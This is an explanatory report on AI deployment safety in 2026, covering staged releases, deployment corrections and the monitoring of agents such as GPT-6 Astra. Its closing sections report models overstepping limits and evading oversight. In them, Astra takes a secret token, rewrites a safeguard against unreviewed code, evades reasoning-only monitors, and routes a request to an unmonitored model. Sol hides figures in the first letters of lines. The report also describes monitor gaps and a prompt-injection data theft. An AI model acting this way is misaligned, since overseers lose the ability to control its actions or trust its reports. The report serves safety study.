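Leaving the main responsibility with the model's developer makes some sense, because the developer can test the model without its refusals and add safeguards for all users. A start-up usually can't do either. But the start-up knows what its robots can make, who its customers are and which experiments they request. OpenAI receives the tool descriptions and the model's calls, which may not reveal what happens in the laboratory. Neither company can assess the whole system alone, so the start-up would need to tell OpenAI about high-risk tools, and OpenAI would need to explain which uses its tests did not cover.

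This arrangement doesn't work with open weights, because the developer may never learn that the start-up exists and can't add safeguards to copies that other people already have. The laboratory may then be the only company able to refuse a dangerous experiment.

### Would reassessing every tool be workable?

A full reassessment for every new tool would be impossible. METR hoped that its recommended elicitation would take only a month. Even at that pace, one team would need 833 years to test a model with 10,000 Model Context Protocol servers one at a time. Frequent assessments could also take experts away from the few changes that matter, and companies might delay security fixes if every tool update required approval.

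OpenAI and the EU Code limit reassessment to significant or material changes. OpenAI assesses models in two stages. It first runs automated tests, with scores set in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. If its advisory group wants more evidence, the group can request a deeper investigation, which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI can also reuse existing safeguards, and it expects most releases to need few new ones.

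Thoroughly testing only material tools keeps the task manageable, but the company has to judge whether a tool is material before it runs those tests, and the most surprising gains come from tools that looked unimportant. Several minor tools can also add up to a major change, as when one tool finds flights and another books them. If the company compares the system after each new tool only with the system just before it, it may never find a material change. It would avoid this by comparing the whole current system with the one it last assessed.

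Companies could also sort tools by what they let a model do. In the earlier example of 100 office tools, labels were enough to find the 3,000 risky combinations of three without testing any. A developer could apply the same method to severe risks by listing the steps in a biological or cyber attack that the model can't yet complete. A tool that lets the model complete one of those steps, such as control of laboratory equipment or a purpose-built layer for network attacks, would require a new assessment. A restaurant-booking service would not, unless it also gave the model a broader ability, such as unrestricted internet access.

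When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it already documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. If it listed specific kinds of tools among these conditions, it would have less room to decide later that an inconvenient change was immaterial. It would still need to review the whole system regularly, because the list could not include tools that nobody has imagined.

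## How does staged release work, and does delay reduce the risk?

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to only a few people, or withholds some of its functions. The developer can then learn what the model does before releasing it more fully. If someone discovers a dangerous combination of model and tool at an early stage, few other people can copy it, and the developer can still change its plans.

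### What a developer can hold back

Developers can stage a release by model size, by user group, by tool or function, or by limits on use. They often combine these methods.

| What grows at each stage | Example | Effect on tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | GPT-2 in 2019 | Users can attach any tool to the version they have |
| User group | Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Users can attach tools, but the developer knows who they are |
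| Tools and functions | GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking functions in September 2026 | The developer blocks some uses for most people, whatever tools they connect |
| Limits on use | A cap on tokens or requests for each account | Long agent runs become slow or impossible |

A withheld function usually remains in the model. The public version of Astra refuses or blocks certain requests that vetted users can make. Anthropic takes the same approach with a pair of models, offering Fable to the public and the less restricted Mythos to vetted organisations.

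Usage limits matter more for agents than for ordinary chat, because agents did markedly better in UK AISI's simulated attacks when they had larger token budgets. A developer can therefore withhold some of a model's ability from new accounts, without changing the model, by capping them at a small token budget. A person with several accounts could get around the cap.

### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI used the term "staged release" in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model whose weights it published in four steps. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Staged release*, an analysis of the practice, quotes OpenAI's account of them:

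1. In February, OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters.
2. In May, it published one with 355 million parameters, and a collection of text generated by all four sizes of the model.
3. In August, it published one with 774 million parameters and a report on the release so far.
4. In November, it published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

The collection of text let researchers use the delay to study the largest model's output for bias, and to train people and software to recognise that output, six months before anyone outside the developer could run the model.

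Testing a smaller version is a poor way to predict how the full model will do on long tasks, however, because a slightly less reliable model may nearly always fail at a task that the full model usually completes. Testers who had only the small model might conclude that neither model could do the task. OpenAI also could not undo any stage of the release, because it was publishing the weights.

Most developers of frontier models now keep the weights and provide access through their own servers, so they can stage a release in more ways and reverse a stage that goes badly. Stein-Perlman points out that the term "staged release" has become vaguer as a result.

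### When is staging worth the trouble?

Stein-Perlman was sceptical that staged release mattered much for closed models, because few releases advanced far beyond existing models and small advances have little need for staging. Staging also adds little if a developer already has tests that draw out dangerous abilities, a safety buffer in case the tests miss something, safeguards that resist attack, and effective monitoring for misuse.

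But Stein-Perlman thought that no company was doing all of this very well, and expected staging to become more important once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. Stein-Perlman tentatively recommended releasing a frontier model at first without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolds, and using that period to find and fix problems. Alternatively, the developer could give fuller access only to trusted users, or to few enough people to monitor closely. In either case, the delay would achieve little unless someone used it to look for problems.

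Readers questioned whether a developer can withhold scaffolds, since users usually build their own. One reply was that the developer could hold back its private scaffold, which might be the best available if the developer had trained the model to use it. Another reader suggested that a developer could block some outside scaffolds by limiting request rates or by offering the model only through its own application.

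How much withholding a scaffold would achieve depends on the task. Withholding Claude Code would have made little difference on METR's tasks, where a plain loop worked just as well, but Anthropic's internal scaffold more than doubled Claude Fable 5's score on a test involving real-world documents.

By Stein-Perlman's reasoning, the case for staged release was much stronger in 2026, because the advances in hacking were large and developers admitted their safeguards were not ready.

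### The restricted releases of 2026

Three companies restricted major releases between April and October 2026, in two cases because the US government intervened.

| Model | Who had access first | What others went without | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations from April, then about 150 more from June | The whole model | About two months, until Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards | It could find and exploit software flaws |
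| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Nobody from 12 June | Both models | Two weeks for a few users of Mythos 5, and longer for Fable 5 | A US government directive |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers from 26 June | The whole model | OpenAI expected a few weeks | A government request, and uncertainty about other tools |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations from 3 September, with paying users due within days | Advanced hacking functions | No end date announced | OpenAI rated it "Critical" for hacking |
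| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted security experts from 30 September | The whole model | 13 days | Possible misuse by hackers |

The companies withheld very different amounts. The public could not use Argon for two weeks, then got the general model. Most Astra users got a capable model almost at once but may wait indefinitely for its hacking functions.

### Mythos Preview and the shortage of patches

In April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and fix flaws before other people had models that could exploit them. Anthropic did not plan to release this version generally. It intended to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, according to a statement that Willison quoted. Willison called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

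After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results up to 22 May:

| Stage of the open-source work | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated at this level by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
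| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed at this level by those checks | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported were patched. Across all severities, the share was about 6%, based on the 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws that Coopersmith (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

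Anthropic gave three explanations. First, many reports were recent, and the industry normally allows 90 days before making a flaw public. Second, the count of patches was probably too low because some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. Third, Anthropic acknowledged that the maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down, and serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

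In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", said there was something odd about the data, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the restriction kept little from attackers, because they could have used another model.

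Anthropic cites evidence to the contrary. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the model may not account for the whole increase. Mythos Preview was also the first model to solve both of AISI's early simulated networks, which is stronger evidence because AISI sets the same task for each model.

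The first stage did change the next one. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners, many of which supply software that other organisations depend on. The company also planned to shift its support from finding flaws towards reporting and fixing them, because that work was piling up.

The restricted release also produced tools that made older, more widely available models more useful for security work. Anthropic and its partners wrote instructions for repeated security tasks, and Anthropic built a scaffold that maps a program's code, sends out copies of the model to search it and sorts the results. Anthropic then began to offer these tools to other trusted security teams for use with its public models.

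### The June restrictions

Anthropic's safeguards developed less predictably. On 2 June, the company wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of abilities like those of Mythos Preview, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Within ten days it released Fable 5 to the public. *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic described its approach as "defense in depth". The company did not expect to prevent every jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals), but aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to use monitoring to detect and stop attacks.

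On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that complying required it to disable both models for every customer. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass a model's protections.

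The directive staged access by nationality, which AI companies had not needed to check. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig saw the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, was still unavailable. This order makes more sense if the concern is who can use a model rather than what it can do, because the government could approve a short list of Mythos customers but not the general public.

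On the same day, 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the government had approved. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI did this at the administration's request. OpenAI said Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. But it acknowledged that Sol could pose unforeseen risks, especially if people combined it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

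The review stemmed from an executive order issued earlier in June, which set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before public release. Developers took part voluntarily, and officials had not yet worked out the details when the restrictions on Sol began.

The lack of a settled process drew criticism. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were deciding "company by company who gets access" without law or oversight. OpenAI did not want government approval of customers to become the long-term default. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found that Fable posed no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones.

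Stamos objects that if attackers can do the same things with another model, blocking Fable takes a tool from defenders and barely hinders attackers. But this argument applies only to the risks that Amazon's researchers examined. It leaves largely open what people might do with Fable once they had built new tools for it, which was the uncertainty that OpenAI described for Sol.

It is hard to tell what anyone learned from the two-week suspension. O'Brien reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had made "significant progress" on the government's concerns, so the suspension probably led to some changes. The clearest effect was on procedure, as Google was voluntarily giving the government early access to a new model by October.

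### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

With Astra, OpenAI instead released the general model but withheld its advanced hacking functions from most users. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got the model first, on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers due to follow within days. A small group of testers would get the hacking functions, which OpenAI planned to extend later through another vetted programme, Daybreak Blue.

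This kind of staging works only if the safeguards on the public version hold. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further checks outside the model to catch requests that Astra doesn't refuse. It also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher-risk, which amounts to staging by user group within a general release.

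Experience with earlier models shaped this release. OpenAI says it has strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch since February 2026. For GPT-5.6, it mainly improved the checks around the model, and for Astra it put more work into the model's own refusals. But Astra was most clearly delayed by the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs, meant for future versions, for longer. A limited release could not have prevented that accident, because it did not depend on outside users.

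Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google said it would gather testers' feedback before making the model widely available. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google would widen access once it was convinced the model was robust enough.

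That took 13 days. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that Google also extended its Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders its most advanced security tools, to hundreds more partners. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists Fairwind among the company's safety measures.

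Thirteen days is long enough for experts to try to get past a model's refusals and report what they find, but too short to repair much software. If a tester had reported a software flaw on the first day, 77 days of the usual 90-day disclosure period would have remained when Argon became generally available. The government's 30-day review covers only a third of that period. Stages this short mostly test the developer's safeguards and give defenders only a small head start.

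A staged release reveals little about tools that people build later. Its protection ends when the last stage begins, unless the developer keeps some limits in place or reviews the model again.

### Does holding a model back make the next jump larger?

Nobody knows everything a new model can do when it comes out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in March 2023 that GPT-4 had a capability overhang, that OpenAI and its partners did not know the extent of its abilities or possible misuses, and that people would discover these together over the following years (quoted in Willison, 2023).

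When Auto-GPT appeared that spring, some people argued that early release was safer. They thought people were certain to turn language models into agents, so it was better to begin with models too weak to do much damage. Society would then meet slightly better agents each year and have many chances to notice and correct problems. If everyone waited, someone might eventually connect a far stronger model to a good scaffold, and a highly capable agent would appear with little warning. OpenAI has a related policy, which it calls iterative deployment, of releasing models step by step and learning from their use.

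Others agreed that the overhang was dangerous but rejected the remedy. They thought models were already very capable at short tasks and mainly lacked the ability to plan and carry out long ones. Improving agents would give models that ability. They wanted developers to stop training more powerful models, because those models would increase the overhang, and to study agents slowly, starting with weak models under tight security. They also worried that a model good at programming could improve its own scaffold without much computing power.

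The two sides disagreed mainly about whether anyone could prevent people from building agents. If nobody could, slowing down careful researchers would leave the work to others, but if prevention was possible, encouraging everyone to experiment would needlessly bring the danger forward.

Suppose the best model's score on a hacking test rises by 5 points a month. A developer that releases every month gives the public six increases of 5 points in half a year. If it instead waits six months and releases once, the final level is the same, but attackers have none of the new ability until then and get the full 30-point increase at once.

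The better choice depends on how defenders use the time. If organisations improve their security only after attacks on them or their neighbours, six small increases will prepare them better. If they can use the model privately during the wait, the delay may be better, because they can repair their systems before attackers get access to it. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, makes this case for Google's programme, calling the period "a vital adaptation window".

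The 2026 cases give each side some support. Without a public release, the Glasswing partners, about 50 organisations, discovered a great deal about what Mythos Preview could do, at least in finding software flaws, where experts knew what to look for. They would have been less likely to discover unexpected uses outside security, such as in chemistry or fraud.

Agents still made large advances after the public had three years of experience with weak ones. Within months, OpenAI's models went from always failing to always succeeding on AISI's hardest network. By then, governments had testing institutes and companies had policies for dangerous models. Early release may have helped bring these about, but it is hard to know how many would exist if agents had stayed in laboratories.

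The attacks that the NCSC observed in autumn 2026 also fit both accounts. Attackers were using cheap models with other people's scaffolds, much as opponents of rapid agent-building had feared. But these attacks were early and clumsy, so they were also the kind of warning that supporters of early release had hoped for. Such warnings help only if organisations respond before attackers become stealthier.

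Nobody has tested the proposal to stop training stronger models. The companies that withheld models from the public in 2026 kept developing new ones, apart from short pauses. An overhang grows when models keep improving while access to them is delayed.

### How long can one company's delay last?

A company's delay protects people only until someone else offers a similar model without adequate safeguards. If one developer waits 12 months and a careless rival releases a similar model after 6, the delay protects people for 6 months at most. During the last 6 months, the first developer loses sales and customers to the rival without providing any further protection.

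In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. The first rivals arrived sooner than that. By August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level, and in September Google withheld Argon because of its hacking ability. Both companies added safeguards before a general release, but Anthropic's lead over other frontier developers lasted only about four months.

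The same abilities also spread quickly to a company's cheaper models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on CyScenarioBench, the test of planning and carrying out an attack, Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, scored 61.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, a lower-tier model, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Anthropic does not release that version to the public, and security teams must apply to use the model's advanced hacking functions. As such abilities reach ordinary models, withholding one exceptional model no longer protects people, and developers depend increasingly on safeguards that apply to all their models.

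Vetting customers also doesn't fully prevent unapproved use, as the illicit resale of closed models shows. A list of approved customers limits who can sign up, but somebody could steal or resell any approved account.

### Who goes without

The first organisations with access to Mythos Preview were mostly large. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with the Linux Foundation. This choice makes sense because a flaw in Apple's or Microsoft's software may affect hundreds of millions of people, and repairing it protects far more people than repairing a local clinic's software would.

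Early access also gives these companies an advantage. CrowdStrike sells security software, and its smaller competitors could not use the same model to improve theirs. Google's Fairwind Program draws its members from Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security companies, so access may depend partly on being a customer. Flynn reports more than 650 partners in September. Partners must limit use to their internal security staff, so organisations without such staff cannot take part.

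Even the larger programmes reach a small share of those who need them. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced security tools. Project Glasswing then had about 200 members, which is one in a thousand if 200,000 need access.

People left out of a staged release go without tools that would help them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would block some legitimate work to fix flaws. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

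Wide access lets defenders make good use of a model without belonging to an exclusive programme. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a product for businesses, used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source projects mostly rely on volunteers. The flaws may also have differed in severity, so the figures do not show that the weaker model was better for security.

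Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to reduce this drawback by letting individual security teams apply for fuller access. Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 describes one verification programme for security work and another for the life sciences. By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Vetting applicants can extend access to more people than a list of chosen partners, but the company needs enough staff to check applications, and it will sometimes reject honest defenders or admit dishonest applicants.

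### Open weights

Staged release depends on the developer's ability to restrict or withdraw the model. When the US government objected to Fable 5, Anthropic disabled it the same day. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could not have withdrawn them, even under a government directive. A developer of open-weight models can publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or offer the model on its own servers before publishing the weights. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot return to an earlier stage, limit tokens, block a tool or keep advanced functions for vetted users.

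A developer can instead try to leave a dangerous ability out of the model. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

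The filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model, which suggests that most of the model's hacking ability came from elsewhere. General programming skill is a likely source, since someone who understands how a program works can often see how to break it. Moonshot could hardly remove that skill without making the model much less useful.

Tools weaken this protection further, because a model with a browser may be able to look up an attack that was missing from its training data, although gpt-oss gained little from its browser in OpenAI's hacking tests. An attacker with enough money could also train Kimi on the missing material, starting from a model that already scored 81%.

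The omission still has some value because honest users lose little, it works on every copy of the model, and a clever prompt cannot switch it off. The model also remained strong overall. Sebastian Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on one independent index on 3 December.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 12 days after the model's release. Argon's restricted stage lasted about as long. Google could still have withdrawn Argon at the end of that stage, but Moonshot could not take back the weights once it had published them.

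## What can monitoring after release detect and stop?

The developer of a closed model handles all of its traffic, so it can keep looking for dangerous uses after the last stage of a release. Monitoring can catch people using a tool that did not exist when the developer tested the model, but it can also miss them or catch them too late.

### A danger that passes the tests

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that has safely sold access to a model for a long time. At users' request, the company raises its limit on prompts per hour. Programs like Auto-GPT, which used to hit the limit after a few minutes and stop, can now finish their work, and start-ups begin selling them to ordinary customers. Journalists then discover that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. Other agents turn out to be stealing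 trade secrets about computer chips.

The model is the same one that passed the company's tests, and only a usage limit has changed. The company learns of the campaign from the press, even though all the traffic went through its own servers. It restores the hourly limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and tells its customers and the relevant government agencies. Several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other restrictions, it lifts the limit again.

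O'Brien and colleagues call such measures deployment corrections and sort them into five kinds.

| Correction | Examples | Effect on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block some people, or admit only approved ones | Agents stop for some users and work normally for others |
| Restrict frequency | Cap prompts or tool calls per hour | Long tasks become slow or impossible |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the context, end fine-tuning | Agents lose a particular skill or lose track of long tasks |
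| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, block certain tools | Agents keep their other tools |
| Shut the model down | Withdraw it from the market, or delete it | Every agent built on the model stops |

A developer can combine these measures. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI soon let its researchers have models run code again in a more limited and secure way, while other work with tools stayed on hold.

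Withdrawing a model is the most drastic correction, and it becomes harder as more products depend on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other companies had built much on either. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to agree in advance with important customers on fallbacks, such as an older model, conventional software or human staff. They also want contracts to permit sudden restrictions, so that developers don't hesitate for fear of being sued.

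OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller case from that year, involving a model for long-running tasks that the company was using internally on a limited scale. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring whole tasks instead of single steps. It then restored limited access.

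### What the developer records and who reviews it

An agent's session can leave a record of the user's requests, each tool call and its result, and the reasoning the model writes before it acts. A monitor often needs most of this record. When the office manager's agent emailed the staff salaries to a stranger, the email alone would have looked like an ordinary message with a spreadsheet attached. The theft would have been obvious only to a monitor that could also see the manager's request and the web page with the hidden instruction.

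Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that an attacker can spread a harmful goal over many innocent-looking turns, so checking each turn separately may miss it. They recommend judging the whole sequence and deciding in advance when to escalate a case.

There are millions of these records, too many for any company's staff to read, so other AI models read most of them. METR (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use models as monitors. The software passes suspicious cases to the security team, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to sort them into real incidents, approved activities such as security tests, and false alarms. The team then adjusts the rules so that the same false alarm does not recur.

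Some decisions have to be automatic. If a model outputs instructions for a new pathogen, a person who reviews the text an hour later can't take it back. But automatic rules cover only dangers that somebody has foreseen, and new tools tend to create dangers that nobody has. To find those, O'Brien and colleagues also recommend repeatedly testing released models and monitoring reports from outside researchers and users, the news, and hacker forums.

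Users' reactions can also reveal problems that nobody has defined yet. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had a reasoning model search users' replies in real conversations for signs that the assistant had done something wrong. This method suits mistakes that annoy users, but it would do little against a user who wants the harmful result, since that user has no reason to complain.

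### How OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI runs two kinds of monitoring on Astra. One looks for people misusing the model. The other, called misalignment monitoring, looks for an agent going beyond its user's instructions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the misuse checks as a sequence:

1. A fast classifier scans every conversation to see whether it concerns hacking or biological and chemical risks.
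2. If it does, a slower model, trained to reason about safety rules, works out what kind of help the response gives and blocks it if the risk is high.
3. In higher-risk settings, another classifier examines the model's internal activity while it is generating text. If the pattern looks dangerous, the software holds back the output until a separate check has either blocked or cleared it.
4. An account that keeps triggering these checks may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human one.

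The last step can lead to extra monitoring, stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for vetted access, the loss of some functions, or a ban. Many of OpenAI's customers are businesses with their own users. OpenAI lets these businesses attach a code identifying the end user to each request, so that it doesn't have to cut off a whole business because of one person.

Misalignment monitoring is newer. The software checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is, for example, sending out sensitive data without permission or deleting things the user wanted to keep. OpenAI based it on its internal system, which grew out of earlier monitoring of many training runs and of its employees' work with Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the public version covers all tool use, but how it can respond to a problem depends on how the customer reaches the model.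 Programmers can choose between two interfaces, Responses and Chat Completions.

| How the customer uses Astra | Monitored for misalignment? | After a serious flag |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex | Yes | The conversation pauses or ends, and the user can sometimes review the actions and continue |
| Responses, with requests that OpenAI can link into one conversation | Yes | The conversation stops and generally can't resume |
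| Responses, with requests that OpenAI can't link | Yes | The customer can receive an alert, but the agent carries on |
| Chat Completions | No | Only other safety checks apply |

OpenAI says the gap in the last row exists because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time through Chat Completions. The gap in the third row is larger, because an agent there can keep working after the software has found a problem. A malicious customer could choose that interface deliberately, but the misuse checks would still apply. Honest customers who have not set up the alerts are the most exposed.

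A flag does not prove that anything went wrong. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to compare the findings with what they wanted the agent to do, and to leave the task stopped if they can't decide. On mobile phones, the software gives no detailed explanation and users can't resume the chat.

Stopping an agent also does not undo its work. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the check runs alongside the agent without holding up each action, so an action may be complete before the software flags it. If an agent is moving 400 files to a new folder and stops after 150, somebody has to work out which files are where, and the alert is of limited help with that. In OpenAI's example, the alert's category is potentially unintended data access. OpenAI also warns that an alert marked as paused does not confirm that the agent stopped.

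OpenAI warned before the release that the extra checks can interrupt legitimate work. It also says this monitoring takes significant computing power, but gives no figure. Some extra computing is unavoidable because another model has to process a record that may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose that 10 of every million sessions are harmful, and that a monitor detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

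| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,009 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 alerts are real, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of sessions correctly. Harmless sessions are so common that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real cases. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take 168 hours. Reviewers would probably grow careless long before they finished, a problem that security teams call alert fatigue.

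A second check reduces the alerts to a manageable number. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 8 real cases and 10 false ones remain. This is one reason to have a slower, more thorough model review what a fast classifier flags, as OpenAI does. The second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, for example if both flag a security researcher's legitimate work as an attack.

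Counting flags by account also helps. If false alarms occur at random, a harmless user with 20 sessions has about a 1 in 5,300 chance of receiving two or more, while an attacker with 20 harmful sessions would be flagged 18 times on average. Honest security researchers are again the exception, because their false alarms are not random. OpenAI partly solves this with vetted access programmes, which let it identify those researchers.

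Figures from OpenAI show how much a monitor's results depend on the severity threshold the company chooses. Before the release, OpenAI had Astra redo the last stage of 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, with another model imitating the tools. The monitor rated 34 of these runs, or 0.063%, at severity 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that prevented it from deploying unreviewed code.

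A team could review 34 such cases in a day. But the monitor also gave 13.6% of the tasks, about 7,400, a severity of 1 or 2, so a company would need a large staff to have a person review every flag. The highest level, reserved for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan, has so far produced only false alarms, apart from tests that OpenAI staged to check the monitor.

A monitor can still be useful even if 99% of its alarms are false. Interrupting 1,000 harmless sessions for a few minutes each may be justified if it stops 9 attempts to break into a hospital, but it would not be justified if it only stopped 9 people from getting a refund they were not entitled to. The false alarm rate a company should accept therefore depends on the harm it is trying to prevent. The company can also pause a task on much weaker evidence than it needs to ban a customer.

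### Reasoning that reveals less

The 90% detection rate in the example depends on harmful sessions leaving visible signs. For agents, some of the best signs have come from the model's written reasoning, which in earlier models often showed plainly what the model was about to do. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

To measure this, OpenAI gave Astra a task and then asked a second model, the monitor, a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, the researchers slipped a hint into the task, and the monitor had to judge whether the hint had affected Astra's answer. The score counted both the cases a monitor caught and those it correctly cleared, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored badly.

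| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Harder to monitor, though less so when it reasoned at length |
| Actions only | Easier to monitor |
| Reasoning and actions | Harder to monitor in most cases |

Most of the decline occurred because Astra often wrote very short reasoning or none when solving a task, which left the monitor little to examine. The improvement in the second row came partly from a test in which both models had to smuggle confidential figures into a document as a side task. GPT-5.6 Sol hid them subtly, for example in the first letters of successive lines, while Astra put them in conspicuous encoded comments. OpenAI concluded that Astra scored better on this test because it was worse at hiding the figures.

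Astra can also control what its reasoning looks like. Researchers told models to follow odd rules while they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning ran to roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. Reading only that reasoning would not have shown how Astra reached the answer.

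These exercises were harmless, so OpenAI also instructed Astra to sabotage a copy of the company's own systems and hide the sabotage. Astra was much better than its predecessor at evading a monitor that saw only its reasoning. It almost never evaded a sensitive monitor built for the test, which saw everything. OpenAI's everyday system did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that summons the security team. In one run, while doing genuine test work, it sent a request to an unmonitored copy of a model and described the change as a small, permitted experiment.

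OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests suggested that the model is much less likely to misbehave. In the Codex experiment, Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the monitor relied on the models' reasoning to judge them, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. Tests that scored the models' actions are more convincing. On very hard hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a forbidden decoy system 55% of the time, and Astra never did.

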